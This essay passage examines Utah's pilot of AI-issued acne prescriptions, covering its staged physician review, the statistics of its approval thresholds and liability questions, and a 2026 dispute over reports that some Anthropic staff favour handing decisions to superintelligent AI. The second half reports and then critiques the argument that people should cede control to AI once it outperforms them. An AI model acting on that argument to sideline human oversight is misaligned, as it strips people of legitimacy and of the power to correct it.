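A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards until the 500th patient, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). After that, they check only a sample. Accounts differ on how often physicians do these reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed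 by a weekly sample, while HealthDay describes weekly reviews followed by a monthly check of at least 10 percent.

*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives two conditions that Nolla must meet before each move to lighter review. Physicians must agree with at least 95 percent of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't get the drug and whose case should go straight to a physician.

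The 95 percent condition is fairly demanding even with 100 patients. If physicians would disagree with a tenth of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, it has only about a 6 percent chance of passing. But agreement may be too easy to get if the physicians see the AI's choice before making their own. The condition on hard stops is weaker at first, though it sounds stricter, because patients with a hard stop are probably rare. If there were five among the first 100, and the AI missed one in five in the long run, it would still have a 33 percent chance of catching all five. With 20 more such patients among the next 400, its chance of catching all 20 would be about 1 percent. Reviewing every case in the second stage therefore reveals more about dangerous mistakes than the approvals in the first, although the patient may already have the drug by the time of the review.

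That risk seems reasonable for the mildest treatments. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300, and some patients would otherwise go without care. The final stage would be less suitable for a riskier drug, because a 10 percent sample can show that the AI is getting worse but will miss nine out of ten individual mistakes.

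It is less clear who is responsible. Each prescription carries the name of a supervising clinician, but in the later stages no clinician writes it or sees it beforehand. That could make the clinician a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures they had little control over. Holland & Knight points out that the state has agreed only not to enforce certain rules of its own, so patients can still sue, and the professional standard of care hasn't changed. Federal law also still applies. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the app is a medical device that needed federal approval before the pilot started.

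An earlier Utah pilot had led to a dispute over who should approve such experiments. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Members of the medical licensing board learned about it from the news, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the programme and arguing that people with medical training should review every such proposal first (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state declined, noting that doctors were still checking each renewal, but it removed two drugs from the programme's list.

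The board had no power to stop the pilot, despite its knowledge of medicine. The elected legislature had passed a law allowing state offices to make such agreements. But the offices would have been wise to consult a body that knew about drug interactions. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews.

### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

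In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued about how far delegation should go if AI becomes much more capable than people. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees expect this to happen and think in many cases it should. These employees argue that once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to keep control. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people ought to prefer once the evidence shows that the cars are safer.

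Mills also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he said that people will "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems give people resources based on what the systems judge worth rewarding, perhaps by criteria derived from human values. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

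Executives at rival companies had been speaking against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with one, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wants people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces the post at length. Amodei points out that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides better or faster than democracy. Even if that were true, he writes, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He thinks the report confused governing society with particular tasks, such as driving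 a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

The two accounts conflict less than the exchange suggests. Mills cited unnamed sources on what some employees think, while Amodei answered for himself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction between governing and doing tasks may cover his remark about safety-critical cases. It fits less well with his remark about distributing resources, but he had offered that idea as one possibility, not a recommendation.

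His argument about autocracy is essentially Estlund's. Even if an AI were correct about what the law should be, that wouldn't give it the authority to make the law. The analogy with self-driving cars doesn't answer this, because a passenger delegates only the driving on her own journey, to a place she has chosen, under traffic laws that an elected government can change. An AI's safety record as a driver wouldn't justify letting it choose the destination or write the traffic laws.

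The line between governing and doing a task is hard to draw in practice, though. Calculating a defendant's risk and checking a welfare claim against tax records are both tasks, but each becomes an exercise of power once a cut-off turns the result into a jail term or a debt. A government that delegates enough of these tasks, along with their cut-offs, could hand over much of the work of governing without deciding to.
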